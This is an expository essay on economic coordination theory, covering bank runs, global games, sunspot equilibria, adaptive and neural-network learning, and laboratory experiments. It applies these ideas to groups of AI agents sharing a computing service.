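Deposit insurance removes the motive to run without turning anyone away. If a government guarantees 1 to people who withdraw and 1.03 to people who wait, nobody gains by withdrawing money they don't need, so the guarantee costs nothing. If all 100 ran anyway, the government would have to raise 20, but it could tax even those who had already been paid, which a bank cannot do. Dybvig considers full insurance probably the most effective policy, as long as somebody also stops insured banks from taking too much risk. Capped insurance leaves large depositors with a reason to run. When many of them ran on Continental Illinois, regulators ended up covering most of the uninsured deposits. Dybvig notes that they bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of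 the benefit.

Both remedies also work for the ten agents that share a computing service. By refusing a seventh reservation, the operator guarantees that the service stays up, so waiting always yields 2 and no agent has a reason to reserve. Alternatively, the operator could promise 1.5 to any agent that waits and finds the service down. Waiting would then be better than reserving whatever the others did, and the operator would pay only if the service failed for a reason other than too many reservations.

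### How private noise can leave one outcome

The depositors above know exactly what the bank's assets are worth, and each knows that the others know it. Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that the second equilibrium of a coordination game can disappear when each player observes the fundamentals with its own small error. Economists call such games *global games*. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) traces how Morris and Shin extended the result to currency crises in 1998 and others later applied it to bank runs and government debt.

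In a simple version, many speculators decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate the central bank holds fixed. The strength of the currency is θ, and the fixed rate collapses if the share of speculators who attack is at least θ. An attack costs c and pays 1 if the rate collapses. Suppose everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1. The rate then collapses if everyone attacks and survives if nobody does, and both outcomes are equilibria.

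Now suppose each speculator sees θ plus a small private error and has no other information about it. The reasoning then runs as follows.

1. A speculator who sees a value far below 0 attacks whatever the others do, since the rate will almost certainly collapse anyway. One who sees a value far above 1 never attacks.
2. A speculator with a slightly higher value than those who are sure to attack knows that many others have seen values low enough to make them attack, so it attacks as well. The same argument applies to the next speculator up. A matching argument works downwards from those who never attack, and the two meet at a single threshold.
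3. A speculator exactly at the threshold has no idea whether its error is high or low compared with other people's. It therefore considers every possible share of attackers, from none to all, equally likely.
4. Let θ* be the strength at which the rate only just collapses, so that the share attacking there is exactly θ*. Weaker currencies attract larger attacks. The speculator at the threshold therefore expects a collapse whenever the share of attackers is above θ*, which has probability 1 − θ*.
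5. This speculator must be indifferent, so 1 − θ* = c.

If an attack costs 0.4, the rate collapses when the strength θ is below 0.6 and survives when it is above. This holds however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also include people who attack no matter what they see. By their equations, if such people make up a tenth of the population, the critical strength rises from 0.6 to 0.64.

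With two players and two actions, this reasoning selects the *risk-dominant action*, the one that is best for an agent who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Suppose reserving capacity always gives a payoff of 1, while waiting gives 1.5 if the other agent waits and 0 if it doesn't. At even odds, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.75, which is less than 1, so reserving is risk-dominant, even though both agents would be better off waiting.

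For the ten agents, the corresponding belief is that any number of the other nine, from none to all, is equally likely to reserve. Waiting yields 2 in seven of these ten cases, an average of 1.4, while reserving yields 1. If each agent had its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the service's capacity, they would therefore all wait, and this private noise would remove the bad outcome. But if the service could support only three reservations, waiting would yield 2 in just four cases, an average of 0.8. The agents would then all reserve, and the noise would remove the good outcome, in which they all wait and the service holds.

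The argument also needs extreme cases to start from. Someone must think the currency could collapse without an attack, and someone must think it could survive any attack. Mitkov (2025), in *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, objects that applying the argument to banks means assuming that a bank could sometimes repay every depositor at once without loss, and that it keeps paying in full until its money runs out, whereas real banks change their payments during a crisis.

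### Sharp public information brings the second outcome back

Suppose the speculators also see a public forecast z of the currency's strength, whose error is the same for everyone. Let σx be the standard deviation of the private errors and σz that of the public error, and let both kinds of error follow the normal distribution. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), restate Morris and Shin's condition. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the forecast turns out to be, if and only if

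σx ≤ √(2π) · σz²

where √(2π) is about 2.51. Private noise enters as a standard deviation and public noise as a variance. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, use essentially the same bound for a model in which the speculators' shared prior belief takes the place of the forecast.

The bound comes from combining the condition for a collapse with the condition that a speculator at the threshold is indifferent. Together they give

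Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (σx/σz²)·θ* = a constant

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The constant depends on the forecast, the cost and the noise, but not on θ*. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π). If σx/σz² is no larger than that, the left side rises all the way and equals the constant once. If it is larger, the left side dips in the middle and can equal the constant three times.

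To see both cases, let an attack cost 0.5, let the forecast be 0.5 and keep the private noise at 0.1:

| | Vague forecast | Sharp forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Public noise, σz | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Most private noise that leaves one equilibrium | 0.627 | 0.056 |
| Actual private noise, σx | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strength below which the rate collapses, θ* | 0.5 | 0.016, 0.5 or 0.984 |

With the sharp forecast, a currency of strength 0.4 can survive or collapse depending on which equilibrium the speculators expect, but only if the forecast is inconclusive, here between about 0.38 and 0.62. A forecast outside that range is clear enough to leave only one equilibrium. The speculators learn more about the currency from the forecast, but they also learn what everyone else is reading, so they can predict one another more easily.

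Better private information might not protect against self-fulfilling crises, although this formula implies that it should. In Angeletos and Werning's model, speculators first trade an asset, and its price reveals part of what they know. The more precise their private information, the more the price reveals to everyone. In the basic version of the model, this effect outweighs the protection that private information provides, so multiple equilibria always exist once private noise is small enough.

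Similar results hold when people watch one another's actions instead of a price, even if the signals are private. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each agent privately observes how far the attack exceeds the currency's strength. Several equilibria exist if the standard deviation of that observation is below about 0.4. A live usage display for a shared computing service would give AI agents this sort of information.

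Lukyanov and Yosifov showed that multiple equilibria can return without any new information if a large investor can secretly pay to defend the currency. The investor pays only when the currency's strength seems middling, because the help would make no difference to a very weak or very strong currency. For one set of parameter values, they proved that there are exactly three equilibria in which all speculators use the same threshold, and that the investor is active in two of them. The equilibria differ in how much help the speculators expect. An operator who quietly adds capacity to a struggling service would resemble this investor, though the result depends on the particular costs and noise.

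### Signals that agents share only in part

Sunspots are usually described as public, like the coloured light that all ten agents watch, but they can also work when each agent sees something slightly different. Game theorist Robert Aumann's concept of *correlated equilibrium* covers this case. Each agent receives its own signal, and the signals may be related. In equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from its usual response to its signal, given what that signal implies about the other agents.

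In the economy Maskin and Tirole studied in *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, only signals that were related but not identical could create new outcomes. Identical signals only produce a lottery over the existing equilibria, as the coloured light does. Independent signals average out in a large population, so everyone knows what the total will be.

For example, suppose each of the ten agents has its own light. In 60 per cent of cases all the lights are green, in 20 per cent all are red, and in 20 per cent seven agents chosen at random see red while three see green. Agents reserve on red and wait on green. An agent that sees green puts the chance of failure at only 9 per cent, so waiting is worth 1.82. An agent that sees red puts the chance that all the others see red too at 59 per cent. In the other cases only six others reserve, so the service would hold if this agent waited. Waiting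 is therefore worth 0.82, and the agent does better to reserve. No agent would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Yet one time in five exactly seven agents reserve, the service fails and three agents get nothing, which is worse than either of the original equilibria. Shell describes a banking model by Gu with the same feature, in which highly correlated signals can produce a full run, a partial run or none.

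Mitkov used almost identical signals to study how often a sunspot would trigger an attack. Suppose two agents can each attack at a cost of 0.3, and each wins a prize if both do. A defender cannot see the sunspot, but makes the prize smaller the more likely it thinks an attack is. Let the prize be 1 − 0.8q, where q is the chance of an attack. When both agents see the sunspot perfectly, any q up to 87.5 per cent is possible, because the prize still covers the cost. The theory then does little to predict how likely an attack is.

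Now suppose each agent sees the sunspot with its own tiny error and attacks when the value it sees is above some threshold. An agent exactly at the threshold thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it. Half the prize must therefore equal 0.3, so the prize is 0.6 and q is exactly 50 per cent. The agents might still ignore the sunspot, but if they respond to it, q can only be 50 per cent.

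With very little noise, a global game predicts that banks with the same fundamentals either all suffer a run or all escape one, whereas Mitkov's model predicts only that they have the same probability of a run. Mitkov cites a study of the American regional banking crisis of 2023 in which some banks suffered runs while others with similar fundamentals did not. This fits his model better, though some unmeasured difference between the banks could also explain it.

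### Agents that read the same data through the same model

These models describe human depositors and traders, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. If many agents are copies of one AI model and read only the same news feed, they share any error in their estimate of the fundamentals, as with a public forecast, and have no private information to set against it. The condition for a single equilibrium therefore cannot hold. If the feed is informative but inconclusive, a run and no run may both be equilibria. Diamond similarly says that a varied group of human depositors helps protect a bank only if no large part of the group watches the same source.

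A shared bias does not by itself make two outcomes possible. Suppose each agent reads different data, such as its own company's usage records, and all of them underestimate the service's capacity by the same unknown amount. Each agent still doesn't know whether its estimate is higher or lower than the others', so the reasoning at the threshold holds. The bias may well lead the agents to a bad outcome, but that outcome is the only one possible. A second outcome becomes possible again when agents can infer the others' estimates from their own.

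Mitkov considers an intermediate case in which two agents' signals coincide exactly with probability λ and otherwise have independent errors. An agent at the threshold thinks the other will attack with probability λ + ½(1 − λ). If λ is one half, this is 75 per cent, a prize of only 0.4 is enough, and the chance of an attack rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But lower probabilities of an attack also become possible. An agent just below the threshold now has more reason to expect the other to hold back, so the agents no longer need to be indifferent at the threshold. The more often the signals coincide, the wider the range of possible outcomes.

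Copies of a language model can give different answers to the same input, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. This randomness could act as private noise if it changed an agent's estimate of the fundamentals and the agent then acted on that estimate. If it affected only the choice of final action, it would make agents harder to predict but would not give any of them information that the others lack.

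Whether copies would behave as these models predict depends on what each expects the others to do. An agent that considers every number of reservations equally likely has a clear reason to wait. An agent that expects the other nine to act alike, and thinks they are as likely to reserve as to wait, has no clear preference, so a slightly alarming status message could lead all ten to reserve. Some experiments test how real models respond by having language models act as depositors, and others by varying how much input the agents share.

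An operator could restore private noise by giving agents different data or different models. With capacity for six reservations, this would favour the good outcome. With capacity for three, it would make overload the only outcome, and the operator would do better to publish a precise capacity figure that every agent reads, because it would then at least be possible for all of them to wait. The operator could avoid choosing between these approaches by limiting reservations, provided it knows how many the service can handle.

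## Theory and simulation of learning: would trained agents find these equilibria?

In the models so far, people mostly forecast correctly from the start. Trained agents have to learn to forecast from data, some of which comes from the behaviour of agents like themselves. Economists study this problem as *adaptive learning*, in which people start with somewhat wrong forecasts, act on them, see what happens and revise. An equilibrium is *learnable* if these revisions lead to it. An equilibrium that revisions lead away from is a less likely source of trouble among AI agents, because training would have to reach it exactly and stay there.

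### How forecasts and outcomes shape each other

Take again the equation x(t) = a·E[x(t+1)], where x is the distance of output from its normal level and a measures how strongly today's outcome responds to the one people expect tomorrow. Suppose people don't know that the normal level is x = 0. They forecast that x will be some number m, and then:

1. Because everyone forecasts m, the actual outcome is a·m.
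2. The outcome differs from the forecast by a·m − m, or (a − 1)·m.
3. People move their forecast a fraction g of the way towards the outcome, so m becomes m + g·(a − 1)·m.

Let g be 0.1. If a is 0.5, the forecast shrinks towards zero by 5 per cent a round. If a is 2, it grows by 10 per cent a round, because each forecast produces an outcome even further from normal. If a is −3, it shrinks by 40 per cent. As long as the revisions are small, m goes to zero whenever a is below 1.

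This is the condition for expectational stability, or *E-stability*. More generally, let T be the rule that turns a forecast into an outcome, here T(m) = a·m. An equilibrium is a forecast that T leaves unchanged, and it is E-stable if the slope of T there is below 1. When a forecast has several coefficients, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes must all have real parts below 1. Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, explain that economists rely on this test because, in many models, if an equilibrium passes it, forecasts estimated by ordinary statistical methods such as least squares also converge to that equilibrium.

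An equilibrium is determinate if a lies between −1 and 1, whereas learning requires only that a be below 1. There are therefore three cases:

| Response to expectations | Equilibria near the normal level | Do gradual learners reach the normal level? |
|---|---|---|
| a between −1 and 1 | One | Yes |
| a above 1 | Many, including sunspot equilibria | No |
| a below −1 | Many, including sunspot equilibria | Yes, unless they come to follow a signal |

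The same test separates the two steady states in Farmer and Woodford's model, where a government pays for its purchases by printing money. In a simplified version, young people who forecast output m produce √(m − 0.2). The slope of this rule is 0.69 at the good steady state, where output is 0.724, and 1.81 at the bad one, where output is 0.276. Learners can therefore reach the good steady state but not the bad one. If they start by forecasting 0.3, they produce 0.316, revise their forecast upwards and eventually reach 0.724. If they start at 0.25, they produce only 0.224 and revise downwards. Once they forecast 0.2 or less, they expect the government's purchases to absorb all output and money to buy nothing, so nobody works for it. Starting forecasts below 0.276 therefore lead to an outcome worse than the bad steady state.

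Learning gives less protection to the ten agents that share a computing service, because they can learn either equilibrium, depending on their starting beliefs. Suppose each agent estimates the chance of failure from the service's past record and reserves capacity if its estimate is above one half. If all ten start with an estimate of 0.6, they all reserve, the service fails every time and their estimates rise towards 1. If they start at 0.4, they all wait, the service keeps running and their estimates fall towards 0.

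### Learning to follow a meaningless signal

Now let people allow for the possibility that a sunspot s affects output. They believe that x = m + b·s, where b is the size of the supposed effect. If the next value of the signal is on average ρ times the current one, they forecast m + b·ρ·s, and the outcome is

x = a·m + (a·ρ·b)·s

A belief in an effect of size b produces an actual effect of size a·ρ·b. If a·ρ is below 1, the belief fades as people learn. If the signal's current value doesn't help predict its future values, ρ is zero and learners soon dismiss the signal. If a·ρ is above 1, the effect people believe in grows. If a·ρ is exactly 1, any belief about the size of the effect is correct, which makes this a sunspot equilibrium. The forecast of the average, m, must also converge, which requires a below 1. Sunspot equilibria in this equation are therefore learnable only if a is below −1.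 When a is −3, for example, ρ has to be −1/3, which means the signal reverses direction on average.

*Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (Woodford, 1990) shows that learners can end up in such an equilibrium in an overlapping-generations economy like the one Azariadis studied. The earlier illustration, in which output n equals E[n'^(−3)], shows how. Suppose the signal takes two values, A and B. The next signal is A with probability 0.405 after an A and 0.783 after a B. People track average output separately for A periods and B periods.

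They might at first only slightly suspect that the signal matters, and expect output of 0.99 in A periods and 1.01 in B periods. Acting on these forecasts, they produce 0.995 and 1.018. The gap is 0.023 instead of the 0.02 they expected, so they raise their estimate of it, which widens the actual gap again. The estimates settle at 0.9 and 1.2, where output matches what they expect. If they had been certain that the signal was irrelevant, output would have stayed at 1 and they would have had no reason to change their minds.

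Not every sunspot equilibrium in this economy is learnable. The one described earlier, in which output moved between 0.8 and 1.2, narrowly misses being learnable. Given its probabilities, if people expect the gap between the two output levels to be slightly smaller than 0.4, the gap they observe is even smaller, and they gradually come to ignore the signal.

Interactions among AI agents are more likely to involve a positive a than the required a below −1. For example, a trading agent that expects a higher price tomorrow buys today and pushes today's price up. If a is above 1, learners move away from the normal level altogether instead of settling into mild fluctuations around it. The ten agents can nevertheless learn to follow the coloured light. If each keeps separate failure records for red and green, and starts with estimates of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green, the estimates go to 1 and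 0. This works even if the light's current colour doesn't predict its next one, because the colour only selects between two outcomes, each of which the agents can learn.

### The form of the forecast matters

Whether people can learn a sunspot equilibrium also depends on how they set up their forecasts. The same fluctuations in x can be described in two ways. One uses the current value of the signal, as above. The other uses the previous value of x and the latest surprise:

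x(t) = x(t−1)/a + e(t)

Suppose people know that the second equation has this form but have to learn the coefficient on x(t−1), which they believe to be B. To forecast x(t+1) from x(t−1), they apply B twice, so the actual coefficient becomes a·B². With a = −3, the correct value is −0.333. Believing it is −0.35 makes the actual coefficient −0.3675, about twice as far from the correct value, while believing it is −0.32 makes it −0.307, and their estimate drifts towards zero. Evans and McGough showed that in this model sunspot equilibria are never learnable from past values and surprises, whatever a is, but that all of them are learnable from the right signal if a is below −1, even though the economy and its fluctuations are identical in the two cases.

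Critics have found it implausible that a real signal would have exactly the correlation the theory needs, such as −1/3. Evans and McGough (2019), in *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria*, replied that the exact requirement comes from using a linear approximation of the economy. The Azariadis illustration is nonlinear and supports a range of correlations. For example, a correlation of −0.32 goes with output of 0.9 and 1.1, and −0.38 goes with 0.9 and 1.2.

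Their reply also relaxes the assumption that people forecast perfectly. In a *near-rational* sunspot equilibrium, everyone uses the best simple linear forecasting rule, although a more complicated rule would do better. For economies with a single forward-looking variable, they found that such equilibria exist whenever the linear approximation is indeterminate, and that people can learn them if they can learn the steady state. Near-rationality suits trained agents better than rational expectations does, since training can at most find the best forecast a model can express.

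### Business-cycle models that fail the test

Several of the models that economists built to explain actual recessions have sunspot equilibria that are unstable under adaptive learning. Duffy and Xiao (2005), in *Instability of Sunspot Equilibria in Real Business Cycle Models Under Adaptive Learning*, studied three of these models: the ones by Farmer and Guo and by Wen mentioned earlier, and one by Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe.

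All three reduce to the same pair of equations. The first gives next period's capital stock from current capital and consumption. In the second, current consumption depends on expected capital, with coefficient bk, and on expected consumption, with coefficient bc. People know the first equation and learn to forecast consumption from past capital, past consumption and a sunspot.

Duffy and Xiao derived the conditions for an equilibrium to be both indeterminate and learnable. One necessary condition is that bc be negative, which means that, for a given expected capital stock, people who expect to consume more tomorrow consume less today. Some values satisfy all the conditions, but they proved that such values cannot arise under the economic assumptions of the three models. The same result holds when people condition their forecasts directly on a signal, so a better choice of forecasting rule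 would not help. Their paper mentions an earlier numerical study in which Packalén found suitable values for the Farmer and Guo model, though these were far from realistic.

This weakens the case for sunspots as an explanation of real business cycles, since nobody has shown how people in these models would have come to follow them. But Evans and McGough report having found learnable sunspot equilibria in several New Keynesian models, the family that central banks use, provided the signal had the right correlation over time.

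### Neural networks as forecasters

People in these models learn a few coefficients of a rule whose form they already know. A neural network is more flexible, because with enough internal units it can approximate any continuous relation between its inputs and its output. Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2024) asked in *Neural Network Learning for Nonlinear Economies* which equilibria such networks would learn. In their model, everyone uses the same network to predict inflation. After each period, the network's parameters move slightly in the direction that would have reduced its latest error.

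In the model economy, the central bank changes interest rates only when inflation leaves a target range. Inside the range, nothing counteracts a change in expected inflation, so a rise in expectations raises actual inflation more than one for one. A version simple enough to solve by hand has an equilibrium in which inflation is often within the range. Learners find it only if disturbances are short-lived and the bank reacts strongly outside the range. When disturbances last longer, learners instead reach an equilibrium in which inflation is always above or below the range. Several equilibria of this kind can exist, and the network's starting parameters then determine which one it learns.

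A second version has more realistic dynamics and a network with 32 internal units. When output depends strongly on its own past, the economy has three steady states. The middle one, with inflation on target, is indeterminate, meaning that many paths lead to it under perfect foresight. Under the trained forecasters' predictions, however, the economy moved away from the middle steady state and spent most of its time near one of the outer two. These forecasts were also good, in that a standard statistical test found no sign of predictable errors in 1,000 simulated samples.

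Ashwin and colleagues conclude that sunspot fluctuations are unlikely if people forecast with neural networks. Their main argument comes from the simpler version, where the network gets a sunspot as an extra input. A sunspot equilibrium exists only if the signal has exactly the right correlation. In that case, if the network's estimate of the signal's effect changes, the actual effect changes by the same amount. Nothing pushes the network back to its original estimate, so they classify the equilibrium as not learnable.

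This is the case a·ρ = 1 from above, which Evans and McGough classify as stable because nothing pushes the estimate further away either. The two papers describe the same behaviour of the belief but differ on whether to call it learning. A belief that persists at whatever size it happens to have offers little reassurance to an operator of AI agents. The result may also depend partly on the model, in which the sunspot operates only inside the target range, where all the relations are straight lines. In the Azariadis illustration, curvature pulls the estimates towards one particular pair of values. The larger simulation produced no sunspot fluctuations, but the network's listed inputs are two economic disturbances and last period's output, so it had no sunspot to respond to.

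An economy of this kind can appear to have sunspots when it has none. Ashwin and colleagues generated 10,000 periods of data from the version with three steady states, without sunspots, and applied a widely used econometric test for indeterminacy. The test favoured the explanation with sunspots by odds of roughly 20 to 1. Anyone relying on market data alone could make the same mistake when judging whether a failure among AI agents was driven by beliefs.

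The last example is closer to a belief-driven failure. Interest rates cannot fall below zero, and the same rules allow both a normal steady state and a stagnant one in which households buy nothing and government spending alone sustains output. Under the trained forecasts, the economy spends long periods near each state, and the forecasts are about right in both. But disturbances to productivity and preferences move the simulated economy between the two, so the example doesn't show that a change of belief alone would be enough to move it.

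### A household that learns from reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. Their agent is a single household that decides how much to spend, save and work. It starts with no knowledge of the economy and learns from the utility it receives.

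The economy has two steady states. In one, inflation is at the central bank's target of 1 per cent a quarter. In the other, a "liquidity trap", it is 0.14 per cent. At each of them, Chen and colleagues tried two tax rules, one that raises taxes enough to keep government debt under control and one that doesn't. They compared their household with an adaptive learner that estimates average inflation and debt:

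| Steady state | Do taxes control debt? | Theory with rational expectations | Adaptive learner | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes | Determinate | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Target | No | Explosive | Does not | Reaches it |
| Trap | Yes | Indeterminate | Does not | Reaches it, less precisely |
| Trap | No | Determinate | Reaches it | Reaches it, less precisely |

In the indeterminate case, average inflation was about 9 per cent away from its steady-state value. That gap is only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but it left the household's money holdings about 12 per cent off. Chen and colleagues attribute the household's success to its judging actions by their long-run reward, which lets it discover that moving away from the steady state doesn't increase that reward, whereas the adaptive learner follows whatever its forecast errors imply near the steady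 state.

Chen and colleagues use a narrow definition of success. They call a steady state learnable if the household's actions converge to that state's values, and they trained the household separately near each one. In the runs for the trap, the household started from inflation between 0 and 0.3 per cent, and if it worked normal hours, its spending choices kept inflation in that range, so it could not easily have reached the 1 per cent target. Inflation settled near 0.14 per cent, not at the edge of the range, so the restriction doesn't explain the whole result. But they warn that a household with wider experience might converge to a point between the two steady states, which would not be an equilibrium.

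They also switched off random disturbances in the comparison and later added some only in the two determinate cases. The household's inputs did not include a sunspot. The experiment therefore shows that a reinforcement learner can settle at an indeterminate steady state, but not whether it would follow a sunspot there.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ashwin and colleagues let forecasts and outcomes influence each other freely and found that the economy leaves the indeterminate steady state. Chen and colleagues repeatedly restarted their household close to such a state and found that it learned to stay. The studies also used different economies and central bank rules. A direct test would take the household that Chen and colleagues trained at the trap, disturb its behaviour slightly and continue training over a range that includes both steady states. If the household returned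 to the trap, the way the agents learn would explain why the studies' results differ. If it left, the explanation would be the restricted training.

### One learner or many

Agents in real groups have to guess what different learners will do. Neither study includes this difficulty, because one models a single household and the other a single shared forecast. The household in Chen and colleagues' study also sets inflation through its own spending, which no single household could do in a market of many small ones. That household gets slightly more utility in the trap than at the target, so the trap is not a failure for it.

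A single learner that controlled all ten agents would discover that the group earns more by waiting, and would make them all wait. Ten separate learners may never discover this, because an agent that reserves gets 1 whether or not the service fails, so its rewards contain no information about waiting. Reinforcement learners occasionally try other actions. But if all ten agents usually reserve and each tries waiting a tenth of the time, an agent that waits finds the service running only about 5 per cent of the time. It earns 0.11 on average and correctly learns that reserving is better. Each agent would have to wait about 29 per cent of the time for waiting to earn as much as reserving.

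Economists have begun to train many learners together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a model by Gabriele and colleagues (2026) in which up to 529 learning households reproduce the distribution of wealth that standard theory predicts. Large groups of learners can thus approach a known equilibrium. The most relevant work it covers on multiple equilibria is by Curry and colleagues (2022), who trained 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government in one simulated economy. When the economy could also export, they found several clearly different outcomes in which no agent could gain much by changing its behaviour alone.

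That comes close to meeting the first condition for a belief-driven failure, that the same fundamentals support at least two outcomes. It doesn't show that a change of belief would move the economy from one outcome to another. The result that no agent can gain by changing its behavior is also only approximate. The researchers tested it by training one agent at a time to exploit the others, and a better-trained agent might have gained more.

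Training choices may therefore determine which equilibrium agents reach. Rawat notes that researchers in this field often acknowledge several equilibria but let the starting point decide among them. He cites the separate training runs of Chen and colleagues as an example and criticises such papers for not testing other starting points. Curry and colleagues had to introduce consumers, firms and the government in stages, because agents that learned independently from the start didn't develop any interesting behaviour. A different order might have led to a different outcome. Developers of commercial agents make similar choices and may not know that these affect which equilibrium emerges.

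### What a trained policy keeps

A learned policy can respond only to what its designers let it observe. A trading agent that receives only prices cannot follow the wording of a news feed, although it may still follow a meaningless pattern in past prices. Evans and McGough's comparison of forecasting rules suggests that an agent may learn to follow a signal it receives directly, but does not learn to follow the same fluctuations when it has to reconstruct them from past outcomes. Designers can reduce the risk by removing inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Language-model agents are harder to restrict, because almost anything can appear in the text they read.

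Training may also end before the agents reach an equilibrium. Rawat observes that for most of the methods economists use, convergence means only that training has stopped changing the policy. The agents might still gain by acting differently, or their forecasts might be wrong in situations they rarely met. Rawat's survey also describes work by Esponda and Pouzo on learners whose model of the world cannot be correct. Such learners may settle permanently on a wrong model because they see only the consequences of the actions they take, and these never contradict it. Someone who finds AI agents stuck in a bad outcome therefore needs to check whether each agent's action is its best response to the others. If it isn't, more varied training could free the agents one at a time, which would not work in a belief-driven failure.

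Developers often fix a policy's parameters when they deploy it. E-stability then no longer describes the agents' behavior, because their forecasting rules don't change with experience. They can't pick up a new sunspot through training, but they keep any they have already learned. Suppose the ten agents learned to reserve on a red light, and the operator then expanded the service to handle all ten reservations. Agents that kept learning from the service's record would notice that it no longer fails on red. Agents with fixed parameters might go on reserving indefinitely, losing 1 each time, even though waiting had become the better choice whatever the others did. Language-model agents are an intermediate case, because they can revise a forecast using results in their instructions or memory while their parameters stay fixed. How they do so has to be studied by experiment, and some experiments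 have them forecast prices in simulated markets.

Retraining starts the learning process again, but in larger steps. Suppose a company replaces its agents' forecasts each month with whatever happened in the previous month. In the equation at the start of this section, g is then 1 and each forecast m becomes a·m. The forecasts converge only if a lies between −1 and 1. When a is −3, gradual learners approach the normal level, but agents retrained monthly would forecast 1, then −3, then 9. Mixing old data with new would stop the swings, as long as the latest month made up less than half of the data. An operator could therefore find agents stable when testing them under continuous small updates, then make them unstable by changing only the retraining schedule.

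## Experiments with people: do irrelevant signals move real groups?

Researchers have to measure how a trained agent responds to a meaningless signal, and economists already know how to do this with people. Since the early 1990s, they have built small economies in the laboratory, paid volunteers based on their performance, and shown them signals that changed nobody's payoffs. In *Believe it or Not*, Battiston and Harrison (2023) require that a laboratory sunspot be random, that it not directly affect fundamentals, and that participants know this. Several well-known experiments fail at least one of these requirements, which limits what we can conclude from them.

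### A blinking square and the memory of a real shock

Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) made the first attempt in *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*. They used an overlapping-generations economy with money, similar to the one in which Woodford showed that learners can come to follow a sunspot. Participants forecast prices, and their forecasts determined the actual prices. The economy had both a steady state with a constant price and a cycle in which the price alternated between high and low. A square on every screen blinked red in odd periods and yellow in even ones.

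The square had no effect by itself, so for the first 16 to 20 periods the experimenters alternated the size of each generation in step with the square's colours, without telling anyone. This made prices alternate too. They then kept the size constant and left the square blinking. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) reports that people's forecasts kept alternating in four of five sessions, though prices strayed far from the predicted cycle. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) adds that the swings were smaller than when generation size was alternating and tended to fade towards the end.

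It is unclear whether the square contributed to this. It changed colour every period, so someone who remembered that low prices follow high ones would have made the same forecasts without looking at it. The experimenters could have separated the two explanations by removing the square after training in some sessions, or by sometimes showing the same colour twice in a row. Without such a test, the experiment is better evidence that expectations formed during a real shock can outlast it.

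### Signals with a shared meaning

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) used verbal signals. Five buyers and five sellers traded for ten periods. If the market price reached 150, the goods' values and costs were high for everyone in that period. Otherwise, both were low. Expecting a high price could therefore be self-fulfilling, because buyers who expected one also expected the goods to be worth more to them. Before each period, the experimenter flipped a coin in front of everyone and announced that the forecast was either high or low.

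The coin's effect depended on the rules of the market. In a call market, where traders submit sealed bids and a single price clears them all, prices followed the announcement in every session. In a double auction, where traders see bids and offers as they arrive, this happened in only four of nine cases. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and in the double auction they could watch the early bids and try to move the price toward the one they preferred. A live display of other agents' actions might weaken a signal's influence in the same way, though it can also help create a second equilibrium.

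When Duffy and Fisher changed the announcements to "sunshine" and "rain", traders in the call market no longer followed them, perhaps because nobody could tell which price "sunshine" stood for. But Fehr and colleagues point out that the traders who heard "high" and "low" had first gone through practice periods in which the announcements matched the price, while those who heard "sunshine" and "rain" had not. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the wording and how much to the practice.

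Fehr and colleagues ran an experiment without this kind of practice. In their game, two players each pick a number from 0 to 100 and lose more the further apart their numbers are. Any matching pair pays the same, but 50 is the safest choice for someone who has no idea what the other will do. Some players also saw a random signal, either 0 or 100. When both saw the same public signal, they almost always ended up choosing the number it showed. People can therefore follow an irrelevant signal without earlier experience of it, if its meaning is obvious.

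In some sessions each player saw only a private signal, which usually but not always matched the other's. When the signals were highly correlated, some people kept following them, although in equilibrium they should have no influence. Suppose the signals match 90 per cent of the time and everyone plays the number they see. A player who sees 100 then expects the other to choose 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Because losses grow with the square of the distance between the two choices, the best choice is the average, 90. If everyone reasons this way and plays 90 or 10, the best choice becomes 82, then about 76, and eventually 50. The finding matters for AI agents that read similar but not identical inputs, because an irrelevant signal in those inputs might move them even where the theory allows no sunspot equilibrium.

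If both players followed the signal, neither lost anything, so the game cannot show whether people would follow a signal that makes the outcome worse for everyone.

### Uncertainty about what others will do

Arifovic and Jiang (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, tested this with a bank-run game. Ten depositors each have 1 in a bank and simultaneously choose whether to withdraw or wait. The bank promises a fixed amount to those who withdraw, then doubles what is left and divides it among those who wait. If it cannot pay all of them the promised amount, those who withdraw share everything and those who wait get nothing. Each depositor gets 2 if all wait and 1 if all withdraw, and both outcomes are equilibria.

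In every period the screen showed a forecast that withdrawals would be high or low. The instructions explained that the computer generated the forecasts at random and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants what would happen. There were 18 sessions of 50 periods, six for each of three versions of the game. The versions differed only in the promised payment, which determines how many withdrawals it takes to make waiting a mistake:

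| Promised payment | Withdrawals by others at which both choices pay the same | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast | Sessions that followed the forecast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| 1.54 | 3 | 3.30 | 8.39 | 4 of 6 |
| 1.82 | 1 | 8.09 | 8.78 | 0 of 6 |

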